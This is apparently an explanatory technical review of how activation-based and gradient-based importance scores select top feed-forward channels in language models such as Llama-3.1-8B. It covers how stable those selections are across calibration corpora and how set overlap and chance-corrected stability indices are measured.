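# How stable are activation-based and gradient-based identifications of important channels in language models when the calibration text changes?

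## What is an important channel, and why does calibration text matter?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its layers contain hundreds of thousands of small units, called channels, and researchers who compress or study these models often want to know which few matter most. To find out, they run a sample of text, called the calibration text, through the model and score each channel either by how strongly it activates or by how strongly the model's prediction error (the loss) depends on it. On every kind of text that researchers have compared, a small share of the channels holds a large share of the measured importance, but which channels those are depends on the score and on the text, which might be encyclopedia articles or computer code, for example.

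### The feed-forward layer and its channels

A modern language model is a stack of blocks with the same design. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. For every token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it. Most experiments in this field use Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. It has 32 blocks, a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, and feed-forward layers 14,336 channels wide (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

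The feed-forward layer follows a design called SwiGLU. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed it as a replacement for an older layer with two weight matrices; SwiGLU has three. It has since become standard in open models, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among those that use it. For one token the computation in Llama-3.1-8B runs like this:

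1. The layer takes in a vector h of 4,096 numbers.
2. Two matrices multiply h. The gate projection gives g = W_gate h and the up projection gives z = W_up h, each with 14,336 entries.
3. Each entry of g passes through a function called SiLU, x / (1 + e^(−x)), which is close to zero for strongly negative x and close to x itself for large positive x. The layer then multiplies the two vectors entry by entry: u = SiLU(g) ⊙ z.
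4. The down projection turns u back into 4,096 numbers, y = W_down u, and the model adds y to the residual stream.

A channel is one entry of u together with the weights attached to it. *Supernodes and Halos* (Cherilyn and Safaai, 2026) defines channel i as the entry u_i, row i of W_gate, row i of W_up and column i of W_down, which gives 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights per channel. Many papers call a channel a neuron. If v_i is column i of W_down, the layer's output is the sum of u_i v_i over all channels, so removing channel i subtracts only u_i v_i from the output.

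Llama-3.1-8B has 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 such channels, which contain about 5.6 billion of its 8 billion weights. The top 1% is about 143 channels per layer, or 4,576 over the whole model. Cherilyn and Safaai call this top 1% supernodes when they rank channels by their gradient-based score, which estimates how much removing a channel would raise the loss.

The gate is one reason to expect the calibration text to matter. Since u_i is a product, it stays near zero whenever g_i is strongly negative, however large z_i is. For example, a hypothetical channel's gate might open mainly at closing brackets in program code. The channel would hardly activate on encyclopedia prose, so any score computed from that prose would rank it near the bottom. On code, it might rank in the top 1% with the same weights.

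### Other units that go by the same names

Studies use "neuron" and "channel" loosely, so their numbers may refer to different objects. For example, *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) counts 4,096 neurons per layer in Llama-3.1-8B, which is the width of the residual stream, not the feed-forward layer.

| Unit | Number per block in Llama-3.1-8B | Effect of setting one to zero |
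|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward channel | 14,336 | One term u_i v_i drops out of the layer's output |
| Residual-stream coordinate | 4,096, the same ones in every block | Later layers lose one entry of their input |
| Attention channel | 4,096 in the queries, 1,024 each in the keys and values | Attention loses one entry of a query, key or value vector |
| Weight row, over all attention and feed-forward matrices | 43,008 | One matrix loses one output |

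*HiFA4* (2026) studies attention channels, looking for unusually large activations in the attention computation of a model's first layer. *RACE* (2026) measures attention neurons and feed-forward neurons separately and finds that the attention neurons recur across domains more often than the feed-forward neurons.

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) audits seven ways to score neurons, and defines a "neuron" as a row of a weight matrix, not an activation. Its results carry over to channels fairly directly for rows of W_up and W_gate. Zeroing row i of W_up makes z_i zero, and zeroing row i of W_gate makes SiLU(g_i) zero, so either one makes u_i zero, just as removing the whole channel would. A row of W_down does not correspond to a single channel, because it combines all 14,336 channels into one residual-stream coordinate. The ranking also differs. Eswar and colleagues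 rank the rows of all layers in one list, so their top set can be concentrated in a few layers, whereas the supernode definition takes the same number of channels from every layer.

### Ablation and perplexity

An importance score is only an estimate of how much a model depends on a component. Ablation tests this directly by removing the component, or setting it to zero, and measuring how much worse the model performs. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token, and lower is better. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so if it gave every token the same probability, its perplexity would be about 128,000.

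Cherilyn and Safaai measured perplexity on the test portion of WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, which they joined end to end and cut into blocks of 2,048 tokens. The intact Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.2. They then removed half of all feed-forward channels. Perplexity rose to 55.8 when they protected the supernodes and removed the lowest-scoring channels, and to 811,894 when the supernodes were among the first channels removed. The second score is far worse than uniform guessing, which means the damaged model gave high probability to wrong tokens. In a separate test, they kept the supernodes but froze each at its average activation. This also damaged the model, while freezing random channels had almost no effect. The model therefore depends on how the supernodes vary with the input, and a constant value cannot replace them.

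These tests are strong evidence that the supernodes matter for encyclopedia prose, but weaker evidence about other kinds of text, because the calibration and test text both come from WikiText-2 by default. A channel that matters only for code would be unlikely to show up in either.

### What happens in a calibration run

Calibration leaves the model unchanged, at least during scoring. The model processes the sample text, software records the activation of every channel at every token, and the scoring formula reduces these records to one number per channel. A gradient-based score also needs a backward pass, the computation used in training to find how the loss depends on each internal value, but here the software uses the gradients for the score and not to update the weights. Cherilyn and Safaai report that collecting activations from Llama-3.1-8B takes about 8 minutes on one A100 graphics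 processor, or about 15 minutes with the backward pass included.

Calibration samples are usually small. *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (Williams and Aletras, 2023) describes the common practice as 128 examples of 2,048 tokens, or 262,144 tokens in all. Cherilyn and Safaai use 64 sequences of 512 tokens, or 32,768 in all. Eswar and colleagues use 128 samples of at most 128 tokens, or at most 16,384 in all, which is a sixteenth of the common amount. Researchers settled on such sizes because more text improved the compressed model little. In *Two For The Price Of One* (2026), a pruning method removed half the weights of the small model Llama-3.2-1B. The pruned model's perplexity on web text was 21.1 with 32 calibration sequences, 19.5 with 128 and 19.1 with 256. The small gain beyond 128 sequences is a good reason to stop there if the aim is a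 working compressed model, but it doesn't guarantee that 128 sequences are enough to identify which channels rank in the top 1%.

A handful of corpora supply nearly all of this text, and they differ more than their shared label of "general" text suggests.

- WikiText-2 has 600 training articles with about 2.1 million tokens. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016), which introduced it, took only articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated Good or Featured, and replaced mathematical formulas with a placeholder.
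- C4 is English web text from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), its filters aim to remove whatever is not natural English. They also drop pages that contain source code, as *Refined Commonsense Knowledge from Large-Scale Web Contents* (2021) notes.
- The Pile combines 22 sources into 825 GiB of text. About 9% of its weighted mix is scientific papers from arXiv and about 8% is code from GitHub, by the figures in *The Pile* (2021).
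- For sharper contrasts, researchers sample code or arXiv papers on their own. Cherilyn and Safaai draw their code and arXiv samples in the same way and at the same length as those from WikiText-2 and C4, so that only the kind of text differs.

A sample from the Pile will therefore usually include some code, while a sample from C4 will include almost none. Neither WikiText-2 nor C4 closely resembles the full training data of the model under study, which Meta's report on Llama 3 describes as roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. Calibrating on WikiText-2, which consists of encyclopedia articles, exercises only part of what the model learned.

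### Two meanings of "stable"

Important channels can be stable in two senses. Concentration recurs if a few channels hold most of the total score whatever the text, and identity recurs if those few channels are the same ones each time.

Cherilyn and Safaai found that the top 1% of channels in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B accounted for between 33.0% and 86.1% of the layer's total gradient-based score, with a median of 58.7%. The highest-scoring channel in a layer typically scored about 2,600 times the layer's average, and the skew was strongest in the earliest and latest layers. Mistral-7B, a model from another developer, had a median share of 59.1%. The same extreme concentration appeared whether the calibration text was WikiText-2, C4, code or arXiv papers.

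Concentration figures don't show whether the same channels are important on different texts. If 143 channels hold 59% of the score on Wikipedia text and 143 channels hold 59% of it on code, the two sets could be identical or have no channels in common. Cherilyn and Safaai draw this distinction. In their data, the concentration persists across domains, but most of the supernodes change. Sets chosen by activation size change less than the supernodes do.

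### Who relies on the channels being the same

Much of the demand for importance scores comes from model compression. Pruning removes parts of a network, either individual weights or whole structures such as channels. Quantization keeps all the parts but stores their numbers with fewer bits. As Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frequency Matters*, both can work on a finished model without retraining it, using statistics from the calibration text to decide what to cut or how to round. Williams and Aletras note that developers drew this text at random because they considered their methods robust to its exact distribution. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) find that many still treat the choice of text as a minor detail, although which 50 to 60% of a model's weights are removed can depend on 128 to 256 sequences.

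Pruning only has to leave a model that works, and two different selections of channels might both do that, so the same channels don't have to recur. Cherilyn and Safaai accept that the supernodes vary with the calibration text, and advise calibrating on text similar to what the model will process in use.

Some quantization methods depend much more directly on which channels are important. *HiFA4* uses calibration text to compute a fixed scaling factor once for each attention channel, to shrink the channels with extreme values. If different channels have extreme values when the model is in use, the factors shrink the wrong ones, and accuracy may suffer. *HiFA4* therefore calls stable channel identity a central assumption and tests it on eight varied prompts. *HADVQ* (2026) gives special treatment to the 1% most sensitive channels. It compares the channels selected with three datasets in one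 model, judges the selections fairly stable, and uses the Pile by default.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain how models work internally, needs even more stable results because it names the units it finds. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) defines "domain-specialized neurons" as the top 0.1% of neurons by their positive contribution to a task. The theory predicts that these neurons will differ between domains, but related tasks within one domain should share more of them. *NeST* (2026) looks for "safety neurons" and checks whether they reappear when the random seed changes and when a different collection of harmful prompts replaces the first. The check is necessary because neurons that appeared with only one collection would reflect those prompts more than safety.

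Eswar and colleagues point out that pruning, interpretability and safety editing all rest on the assumption that the score separates important components from unimportant ones. A common and easy check is whether the score ranks components similarly on different samples of text. Whether similar rankings justify confidence in the score depends on what it measures.

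## How do activation-based and gradient-based scores rank channels?

The most direct way to rank channels would be to remove each one in turn and measure the rise in loss. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 feed-forward channels, and one forward run over Cherilyn and Safaai's calibration text takes about 8 minutes, so testing every channel would take about seven years on one A100 GPU. Researchers therefore estimate the importance of all channels together, from one or a few runs. Activation-based scores measure how large a channel's signal is. Gradient-based scores also measure how strongly the model's output responds to the signal, and that response can change with the text even when the signal doesn't.

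### Scores without a gradient

The simplest score is the mean absolute activation, E[|u_i|], where E is the average over all calibration tokens. A channel ranks high if it activates strongly on typical tokens. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) give the usual reasoning in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, which is that a feature probably matters little for the task if its detector's output is small.

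Activation power, E[u_i²], averages squared activations, so rare large values count for more than they do in mean absolute activation. Suppose one channel has an activation of 1 at every token, and another has an activation of 20 at one token in a hundred and zero elsewhere. The first channel ranks higher by mean absolute activation (1 against 0.2), but the second ranks higher by activation power (4 against 1).

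Both formulas leave out the weights, although a channel with a large u_i adds little to the layer's output if its column v_i is tiny. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, combined the two in a method called Wanda, which scores single weights:

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

Here X_j contains the values of input j over all calibration tokens, and ‖X_j‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A weight of 0.1 on an input of typical size 100 contributes 10, while a weight of 1 on an input of size 1 contributes 1. Pruning by weight size alone would remove the first, which contributes more. This matters in language models because a few inputs are about 100 times larger than the rest.

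Wanda compares a weight only with others in the same row of the matrix, which Sun and colleagues found worked consistently better for language models than comparing across a whole layer. To rank whole rows or channels, later researchers summed these scores in different ways. Eswar and colleagues score row i as the sum over j of |W_ij| · RMS(X_j), where RMS is the root mean square. For W_up and W_gate, the inputs are the 4,096 entries of h, which all rows of the matrix share. Row i therefore ranks high if it has large weights on the large entries of h, even if channel i never activates. The calibration text can affect the ranking within such a matrix only through the RMS values of those 4,096 entries. This severely limits how much the ranking can change with the text and how much it can reflect what a particular channel does. Cherilyn and Safaai sum over all of a channel's weights, including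 its column of W_down. The input to that column is u_i, so their score includes the channel's own activation.

*HADVQ* uses a related score to find sensitive channels:

score_j = h_j · ‖w_j‖²

In this formula, h_j is the mean square of input j (not an entry of the vector h), and w_j is column j of the weight matrix. Up to a constant, the score is the sum of the squared Wanda scores down the column. For W_down, the input is u_j and the column is v_j, so the score is E[u_j²] · ‖v_j‖². This is the mean squared length of u_j v_j, the vector that the channel adds to the layer's output. A channel ranks high if it activates strongly and has large output weights.

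*HADVQ* uses an activation-based score, although it calls the source of h_j a "proxy Hessian". A Hessian is a matrix of second derivatives, usually of the loss, but here they are derivatives of the squared change in one matrix's output when quantization alters its weights. They depend only on the average products of the inputs, E[xxᵀ], and the formula contains no loss gradient. A channel could therefore rank near the top even if it adds a long vector that later layers hardly use.

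The method in *RACE* also needs only forward passes. At each token it computes u_j (v_j · d), where d is the layer's total output scaled to length one. The value is large if the channel pushes the residual stream in the same direction as the whole layer. The final score is roughly the average of these values minus a margin for uncertainty, so a channel that contributes steadily ranks above one with the same average but erratic contributions.

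### Scores with a gradient

The gradient s_i = ∂L/∂u_i is the change in the loss L per unit change in u_i. Since the channel affects the rest of the model only through its column v_i, s_i equals v_i · g_y, where g_y is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output y. Removing the channel changes its activation by −u_i, so a linear estimate of the change in loss is −u_i s_i. The product u_i s_i is called gradient times activation. A channel needs both a large activation and a large gradient to score high.

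The way scores are combined across tokens makes a large difference. *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the signed product, its absolute value and its square. Signed products can cancel when averaged. For example, +0.5 on one token and −0.5 on another average to zero, while their absolute values average to 0.5.

Such cancellation is normal in a trained model. Scaling u_i has the same effect as scaling the weights in v_i by the same factor. After successful training, no small change to the weights lowers the average training loss, so the average of u_i s_i over the training text is close to zero. Molchanov and colleagues argued that the spread around zero is still informative, and took absolute values. *RACE*, which uses gradient times activation as a baseline, averages only the positive part.

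A gradient describes the loss only near the current activation, so gradient times activation can miss the effect of removing a channel. Suppose an output rises one-for-one with a channel's activation up to 1 and is flat beyond that, and the activation is 2. The gradient there is zero, so the product is zero, yet removing the channel would lower the output by 1. The integrated gradients method addresses this by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points between zero and the actual activation, then multiplying by the activation. In the example, the gradient is 1 over half of that range and 0 over the other half, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives the correct answer of 1.

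Eswar and colleagues use 16 such points, while Song and colleagues note a recommendation of more than 50. The extra computation may not always help. When Song and colleagues switched off low-scoring neurons in the small model Phi-2, its accuracy held up about equally well whether they had scored the neurons with integrated gradients or the signed product.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards from the output, but it divides up a fixed total, which is the output value to be explained. Each unit that helped produce the output gets a share, called its relevance, roughly in proportion to its contribution. If a unit received 8 from one input and 2 from another, those inputs get 80% and 20% of its relevance. This repeats layer by layer, and a channel ranks high if much of the output traces back through it. Although LRP replaces the ordinary gradient with these sharing rules,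 it belongs with the gradient-based scores because it needs a similar backward pass and depends on which output the researcher chooses to explain. Eswar and colleagues use AttnLRP, a version with additional rules for attention layers.

### Deriving the loss proxy

The loss proxy (LP), which Cherilyn and Safaai use to define supernodes, is half the average squared product of activation and gradient:

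LP_i = ½ E[(u_i s_i)²]

It follows from setting one channel to zero and estimating the damage.

1. Setting u_i to zero changes the layer's output by Δy = −u_i v_i.
2. To second order, the loss changes by g_y · Δy + ½ Δyᵀ H_y Δy, where H_y is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to y. The first term is −u_i s_i. Its average should be close to zero in a trained model, so the derivation drops it.
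3. H_y is far too expensive to compute. The Fisher/Gauss–Newton approximation replaces it with the Fisher matrix F_y, the average of g_y g_yᵀ when the next token comes from the model's own predictions. The expected rise in loss is then ½ E[u_i² v_iᵀ F_y v_i].
4. The gradient for the actual next token in the calibration text replaces that average, so F_y becomes g_y g_yᵀ. Since v_iᵀ g_y g_yᵀ v_i = (v_i · g_y)² = s_i², the result is ½ E[(u_i s_i)²].

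The final formula contains no second derivatives, and one ordinary backward pass supplies s_i for every channel.

Each shortcut has a drawback. Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning*, derived a closely related formula for image networks. They dropped the first-order term because they assumed training had reached a minimum, and found that keeping it made pruning worse. *MoreauPruner* (2024) repeats an objection to dropping this term from earlier work on language models. Calibration text is not training text, so the gradient on it need not average to zero. This objection should matter more for text that is unlike most of the training data.

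The Fisher steps also depend on the text. Theis and colleagues show that replacing the second derivatives with observed data is exact if the model's predicted probabilities match the true ones. LP would therefore be less accurate on code for a model that predicts code worse than prose. A second-order estimate is also most reliable for small changes, and zeroing a channel with a very large activation is not a small change. Cherilyn and Safaai acknowledge that LP may miss nonlinear effects.

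LP can also be read as half the average square of −u_i s_i, the first-order change in loss at one token. This reading needs no Fisher matrix and doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum, but it changes the meaning of LP to how much the loss moves at individual tokens, in either direction. A channel whose removal would raise the loss by 0.1 at half of the tokens and lower it by 0.1 at the other half gets the same LP as one whose removal would raise the loss by 0.1 at every token.

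### The origin in *Optimal Brain Damage*

The approach goes back to *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989), which defined the importance of a weight as the change in training error from deleting it. The paper estimated this change as ½ H_kk w_k², where w_k is the weight and H_kk is the second derivative of the error with respect to it. Its network for reading handwritten digits had about 2,600 free weights, so the full matrix of second derivatives had 6.5 million entries. The paper therefore kept only the diagonal, which assumes that the effect of deleting several weights is the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone.

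Predicted and actual error agreed well up to about 800 deleted weights, or 30%. Beyond that they diverged, partly because the ignored interactions between weights became important. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced the successor method Optimal Brain Surgeon, objected to the diagonal assumption.

Later work scored whole units instead of individual weights, and used squared gradients instead of second derivatives. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) starts from the squared change in loss when a neuron is removed, and Cherilyn and Safaai cite it as a basis for LP. Their contribution is what they found about feed-forward channels using LP, and they don't present the scoring method as new. LP scores each channel separately, as *Optimal Brain Damage* did with weights. But Song and colleagues found that switching off some neurons in a language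 model changes the scores of others in the same layer and in later ones, so a ranking computed on the intact model may not hold after some channels are removed.

### Two channels on two texts

An invented example shows how changing the calibration text can change the gradient-based choice of channel but not the activation-based one. Channel A has a large activation, but the loss is barely sensitive to it. Channel B has a small activation, and the loss is ten times as sensitive to it on code as on prose. For simplicity, each value is the same at every token.

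| Channel and text | u | s | Activation power, u² | LP, ½(u·s)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A on prose | 10 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.005 |
| A on code | 10 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.005 |
| B on prose | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.00125 |
| B on code | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 |

If the top set holds only one channel, activation power picks A on both texts. LP picks A on prose, where A scores four times as high as B, and B on code, where B scores 25 times as high as A. Channel B's activation is 1 throughout both texts, so no score computed only from activations and weights could reflect the change in B's sensitivity. LP also squares sensitivity, so a tenfold rise in sensitivity becomes a hundredfold rise in LP.

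If a channel's activation changes between texts while its gradient stays fixed, activation power and LP change by the same factor. LP therefore has one more way to vary than activation power. But the two factors could also offset each other, with s falling wherever u rises, which would make LP the steadier score. Measurement is needed to determine which case is typical.

The two scores rank real channels differently. Across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Cherilyn and Safaai found a median rank correlation of only 0.32 between LP and activation power, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation between LP and the length of v_i was close to zero, so large output weights don't explain a high LP either.

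Real values also vary from token to token, so very few tokens can account for a channel's squared score. Cherilyn and Safaai average over 32,768 tokens. A channel with u·s = 10 at one token and zero at the others would have an LP of about 0.0015, slightly more than channel B's score on prose, to which every token contributes equally.

### Choices that change the set before the text does

Two studies can use the same model, text and formula and still select different channels if one ranks channels within each layer and the other ranks them across the whole model. Scores often differ in scale between layers, so a global ranking may select channels mostly from a few layers. *RACE* found that its scores rise with depth and that late layers would dominate a global ranking, so it selects a fixed number of neurons from every layer, as the supernode definition does. Molchanov and colleagues kept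 a global ranking but first divided each score by the overall size of the scores in its layer.

In Eswar and colleagues' single list across all layers, LRP and integrated gradients favoured early and middle layers, while Wanda increasingly favoured late ones, although all three used the same WikiText-2 samples. A global list can also change when only the scale of the scores changes in some layers. Suppose using code as the calibration text doubled every gradient in the last ten layers and changed nothing else. Rankings within each layer would stay the same, but the global top set would include more channels from those layers.

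Another choice is which tokens enter the average. *RACE* tested this on the model Qwen3-4B with MBPP+, a collection of short Python problems. It scored neurons on the model's answers, excluded those that also ranked high on WikiText-2, and then silenced the top 1% of feed-forward neurons in each layer. With the same problems and formula, accuracy on MBPP+ fell from 82% to 3% when the scores came from every token of the answers, but only to 70% when they came from the first token of each answer. *RACE* attributes the smaller drop to the smaller number of observations, although the test also changed where in the answer those observations came from.

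The order of summing and squaring can also change how channels rank. LP squares the product u·s at each token and then averages, while Theis and colleagues sum the products over all positions in an image and then square the total. If a two-token text has products of +0.5 and −0.5, squaring first gives an average of 0.25, while summing first gives zero. Summing first is closer to what ablation does to a whole text, because ablation removes a channel at every token at once. Papers may call both versions Fisher scores.

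Gradient-based scores also require a choice of output to differentiate. Cherilyn and Safaai use the ordinary next-token loss. *RACE* computes its gradient baselines from the benchmark's answer token, so channels that help with the answer score higher than channels that help with the surrounding text. In their refusal experiments, Eswar and colleagues use how strongly the model favours words that begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", over words that begin a compliant reply, such as "Sure". They measure this at the last position of the prompt and compare harmful prompts with matched harmless ones. A channel essential for grammar could rank high under the next-token loss and low under this measure. Mean activation doesn't require choosing an output, so on a given text it ranks channels the same way whatever behaviour the researcher wants to study.

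### What the scores cost

In Cherilyn and Safaai's experiments, adding the backward pass for LP raised calibration time on Llama-3.1-8B from about 8 minutes to about 15, which is still short. Memory can be a tighter limit than time, because a backward pass needs intermediate values that a forward pass can discard. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) describes both gradient computation and memory use as problems that earlier improvements failed to remove.

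Gradient-based scores also differ in how much computation they need. Eswar and colleagues classify Wanda and mean activation as needing only forward passes, LRP as needing one backward pass, and integrated gradients with 16 points as needing 16 backward passes. Calibration on their small sample still took less than 15 minutes of processor time per model.

*RACE* reports a much higher overhead for gradients than Cherilyn and Safaai's near doubling. On Qwen3-4B, with 64 input tokens and 16 generated ones, gradient times activation and LRP each added about 144 times the computation of ordinary forward inference, while the forward-only score of *RACE* added 0.63 times. The difference in the gradient figures probably reflects how the software ran. A backward pass takes roughly twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, and Qwen3-4B has 36 blocks with two layers each, so a separate backward pass for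 each of the 72 layers would add about 144 times the forward computation. LP avoids this by recording the gradients of all layers during a single backward pass.

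## How is the overlap between two sets measured, and how much arises by chance?

Researchers compare the top-scoring channels from two texts by counting how many appear in both sets. They convert this count into a percentage in different ways, so the same count can be reported as 6% or 11%. Set size also matters, because large sets overlap a good deal even when the channels are chosen at random.

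### Jaccard similarity and the shared fraction

Let A and B be two top sets of k channels each, with r channels in common. The shared fraction is the common part of one set:

s = r / k

Jaccard similarity divides instead by the number of channels that are in either set. Adding the sizes of A and B counts the common channels twice, so that number is 2k − r:

J = r / (2k − r)

Dividing the numerator and denominator by k gives J = s/(2 − s), and solving for s gives s = 2J/(1 + J). Both measures are 0 for sets that share no channels and 1 for identical sets, but J is lower than s in between. Two sets that share half their channels have a Jaccard similarity of one third, and for small overlaps J is about half of s.

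Most papers report either the Jaccard similarity or the shared fraction, but not both. Cherilyn and Safaai report both for one comparison, between the top 1% by LP and the top 1% by activation size in Llama-3.1-70B. The Jaccard similarity is 8.4% and the shared fraction is 15.4%, which agrees with the formula relating the two, up to rounding.

Comparing overlap figures from different papers without converting them to the same measure can reverse which one is larger. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) trained a small model from scratch and found that two related grammar tasks shared 14.0% of their top neurons after the first training step. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports an average Jaccard similarity of 12.9% between tasks in the same domain. Li and Li's 14.0% is a shared fraction, which converts to a Jaccard similarity of 7.5%. Even after conversion,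 the two figures are not comparable, because Li and Li's top sets hold 1% of the neurons and the other paper's hold 0.1%. Li and Li decline to compare them.

The conversion is exact for one pair of sets but approximate for an average. Suppose the shared fraction is 0 in half of a model's layers and 0.4 in the other half. The average shared fraction is 0.2, but the average Jaccard similarity is 0.125, which the formula converts to a shared fraction of 0.222.

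When two sets differ greatly in size, J can be low even if the smaller set lies entirely inside the larger one. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, compared gene lists of varying length and therefore reported both Jaccard similarity and the overlap coefficient, which divides r by the size of the smaller set.

### The overlap between random sets

Suppose A and B are independent random selections of k channels from a layer with n channels, and let p = k/n. Each channel in A then has probability p of also being in B, so the expected number in common is kp, or k²/n, and the expected shared fraction is p. Two sets of equal size with shared fraction s have Jaccard similarity s/(2 − s), so the chance level for Jaccard similarity is about p/(2 − p).

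| Size of top set | Channels per layer in Llama-3.1-8B | Expected in common by chance | Chance level of J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14 | 0.014 | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 143 | 1.4 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 717 | 36 | 0.026 |
| 30% | 4,301 | 1,290 | 0.176 |

Cherilyn and Safaai found an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.06 between supernode sets from different domains. At a similarity of 0.06, two top sets of 143 channels out of 14,336 would share a fraction of 0.12/1.06, or 0.113, of their channels, which is about 16. Two random sets of that size would share 1.4 on average. The overlap is about eleven times the chance level, and the probability that two random sets would share 16 or more channels is below one in 100 billion.

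An overlap of 16 channels out of 143 is good evidence that the score responds to something in the model that both texts bring out. But the other 127 channels change with the text, so the score would be a poor basis for a list of the model's important channels.

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (Blicharz and Grunwald, 2026) reports both the raw overlap and the chance level for a different selection problem, finding the neurons in BERT, an older language model, that best distinguish AI-written from human text. Blicharz and Grunwald repeated the selection 15 times for each of six text generators, and each run picked roughly 60 to 85 of 9,216 neurons. The average Jaccard similarity between runs was between 0.67 and 0.76, depending on the generator, against a chance level of 0.003 to 0.005, or 150 to 230 times chance. Neurons selected for different generators overlapped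 much less, at about 24 times chance. The similarity between runs for the same generator probably overstates how well the selection would repeat on new text, because each run used four fifths of the same collection, so any two runs shared most of their texts.

### Indices that correct for chance

A multiple of chance has no fixed upper limit, which makes it hard to say what counts as high. Statisticians met this problem earlier in feature selection, the task of choosing which input variables a statistical model should use. The standard correction dates from 2007, when Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, set three requirements for a measure of agreement between two sets of equal size. It should rise with the number of common features, it should have limits that don't depend on the size of the sets, and it should have a constant value for random sets. Kuncheva's index takes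 the overlap above chance and divides it by the largest possible overlap above chance:

I = (r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n) = (s − p) / (1 − p)

The index is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. In Kuncheva's example, two runs each select three of ten features, and two of the selected features are the same. Two random sets of three would share 0.9 features on average, so the index is (2 − 0.9)/(3 − 0.9), or 0.52. For the pair of top sets with J = 0.06, the index is (0.113 − 0.01)/0.99, or about 0.10.

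The correction makes little difference when each set holds 1% of the channels, lowering the value only from 0.113 to 0.104, but it matters a great deal for larger sets. Two sets that each hold 30% of the channels and have a Jaccard similarity of 0.176 have an index of 0, meaning they overlap no more than expected by chance, although the similarity might suggest a weak relationship.

The index can also be negative, which means that two selections overlap less than they would by chance. Eswar and colleagues used the same text to compute different scores for Llama-3.1-8B, then compared which attention rows each score would remove when 30% of all the model's rows were removed. The rows chosen by LRP and by mean activation had a Jaccard similarity of 0.008, far below the 0.173 between the rows chosen by LRP and those chosen at random.

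By 2018 the literature contained at least 15 measures of stability. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, tested them against five requirements:

1. The measure is defined for any collection of sets, including sets of different sizes.
2. It falls whenever the selection of individual features becomes more variable.
3. Its upper and lower bounds don't depend on the number of features or on how many the method selects.
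4. It reaches its maximum if all the sets are identical, and only then.
5. Its expected value is constant when the selection is random.

None of the 15 met all five. Jaccard similarity fails only the last, and Kuncheva's index fails only the first. Nogueira and colleagues therefore proposed a new measure, which works on any number of sets at once. In terms of channels, suppose M calibration texts give M top sets, and let q_i be the fraction of those sets that contain channel i. The variance of its selection is

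v_i = M/(M − 1) · q_i (1 − q_i)

This is zero for a channel that is in every set or in none, and largest for one that is in half of them. The stability is

Φ = 1 − (average of v_i over all channels) / (p (1 − p))

where p is the average fraction of channels per set. The denominator is the variance that random selection would produce, so Φ is 1 when every text selects the same channels and averages 0 when the selections are random.

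With two sets of 143 channels and 16 in common, 254 channels are in exactly one set. Each of these has q_i = ½ and v_i = ½, and all other channels have zero variance. The average variance over 14,336 channels is 0.00886, the denominator is 0.00988, and Φ is 0.10, the same as Kuncheva's index. Nogueira and colleagues prove that the two measures always agree when all sets have the same size. Their measure also applies to sets of different sizes, which is useful for a global ranking like that of Eswar and colleagues, where the number of rows selected from a given layer may differ from text to text.

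To interpret the values, Nogueira and colleagues borrow a scale for agreement between human raters. Values below 0.40 count as poor and values above 0.75 as excellent. The cut-offs are conventions, but 0.10 is clearly poor on this scale, even though it is far above chance.

They also derive confidence intervals, which assume that the sets come from independent samples of one population. Repeated samples of Wikipedia text can meet that condition. Four hand-picked domains, such as encyclopedia articles, web pages, code and scientific papers, are not a random sample of all text, so an interval computed from them would not show how much a fifth domain might differ.

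### How the cut-off changes the figure

The 1% cut-off is a convention, and moving it changes the reported overlap. Cherilyn and Safaai tested this on the overlap between the LP and activation-based top sets of Llama-3.1-8B. The other columns of this table are approximations calculated from their average Jaccard values with the formulas above.

| Size of top set | J | Shared fraction | Multiple of chance | Kuncheva's index |
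|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.028 | 0.054 | 54 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.054 | 0.102 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.099 | 0.180 | 3.6 | 0.14 |

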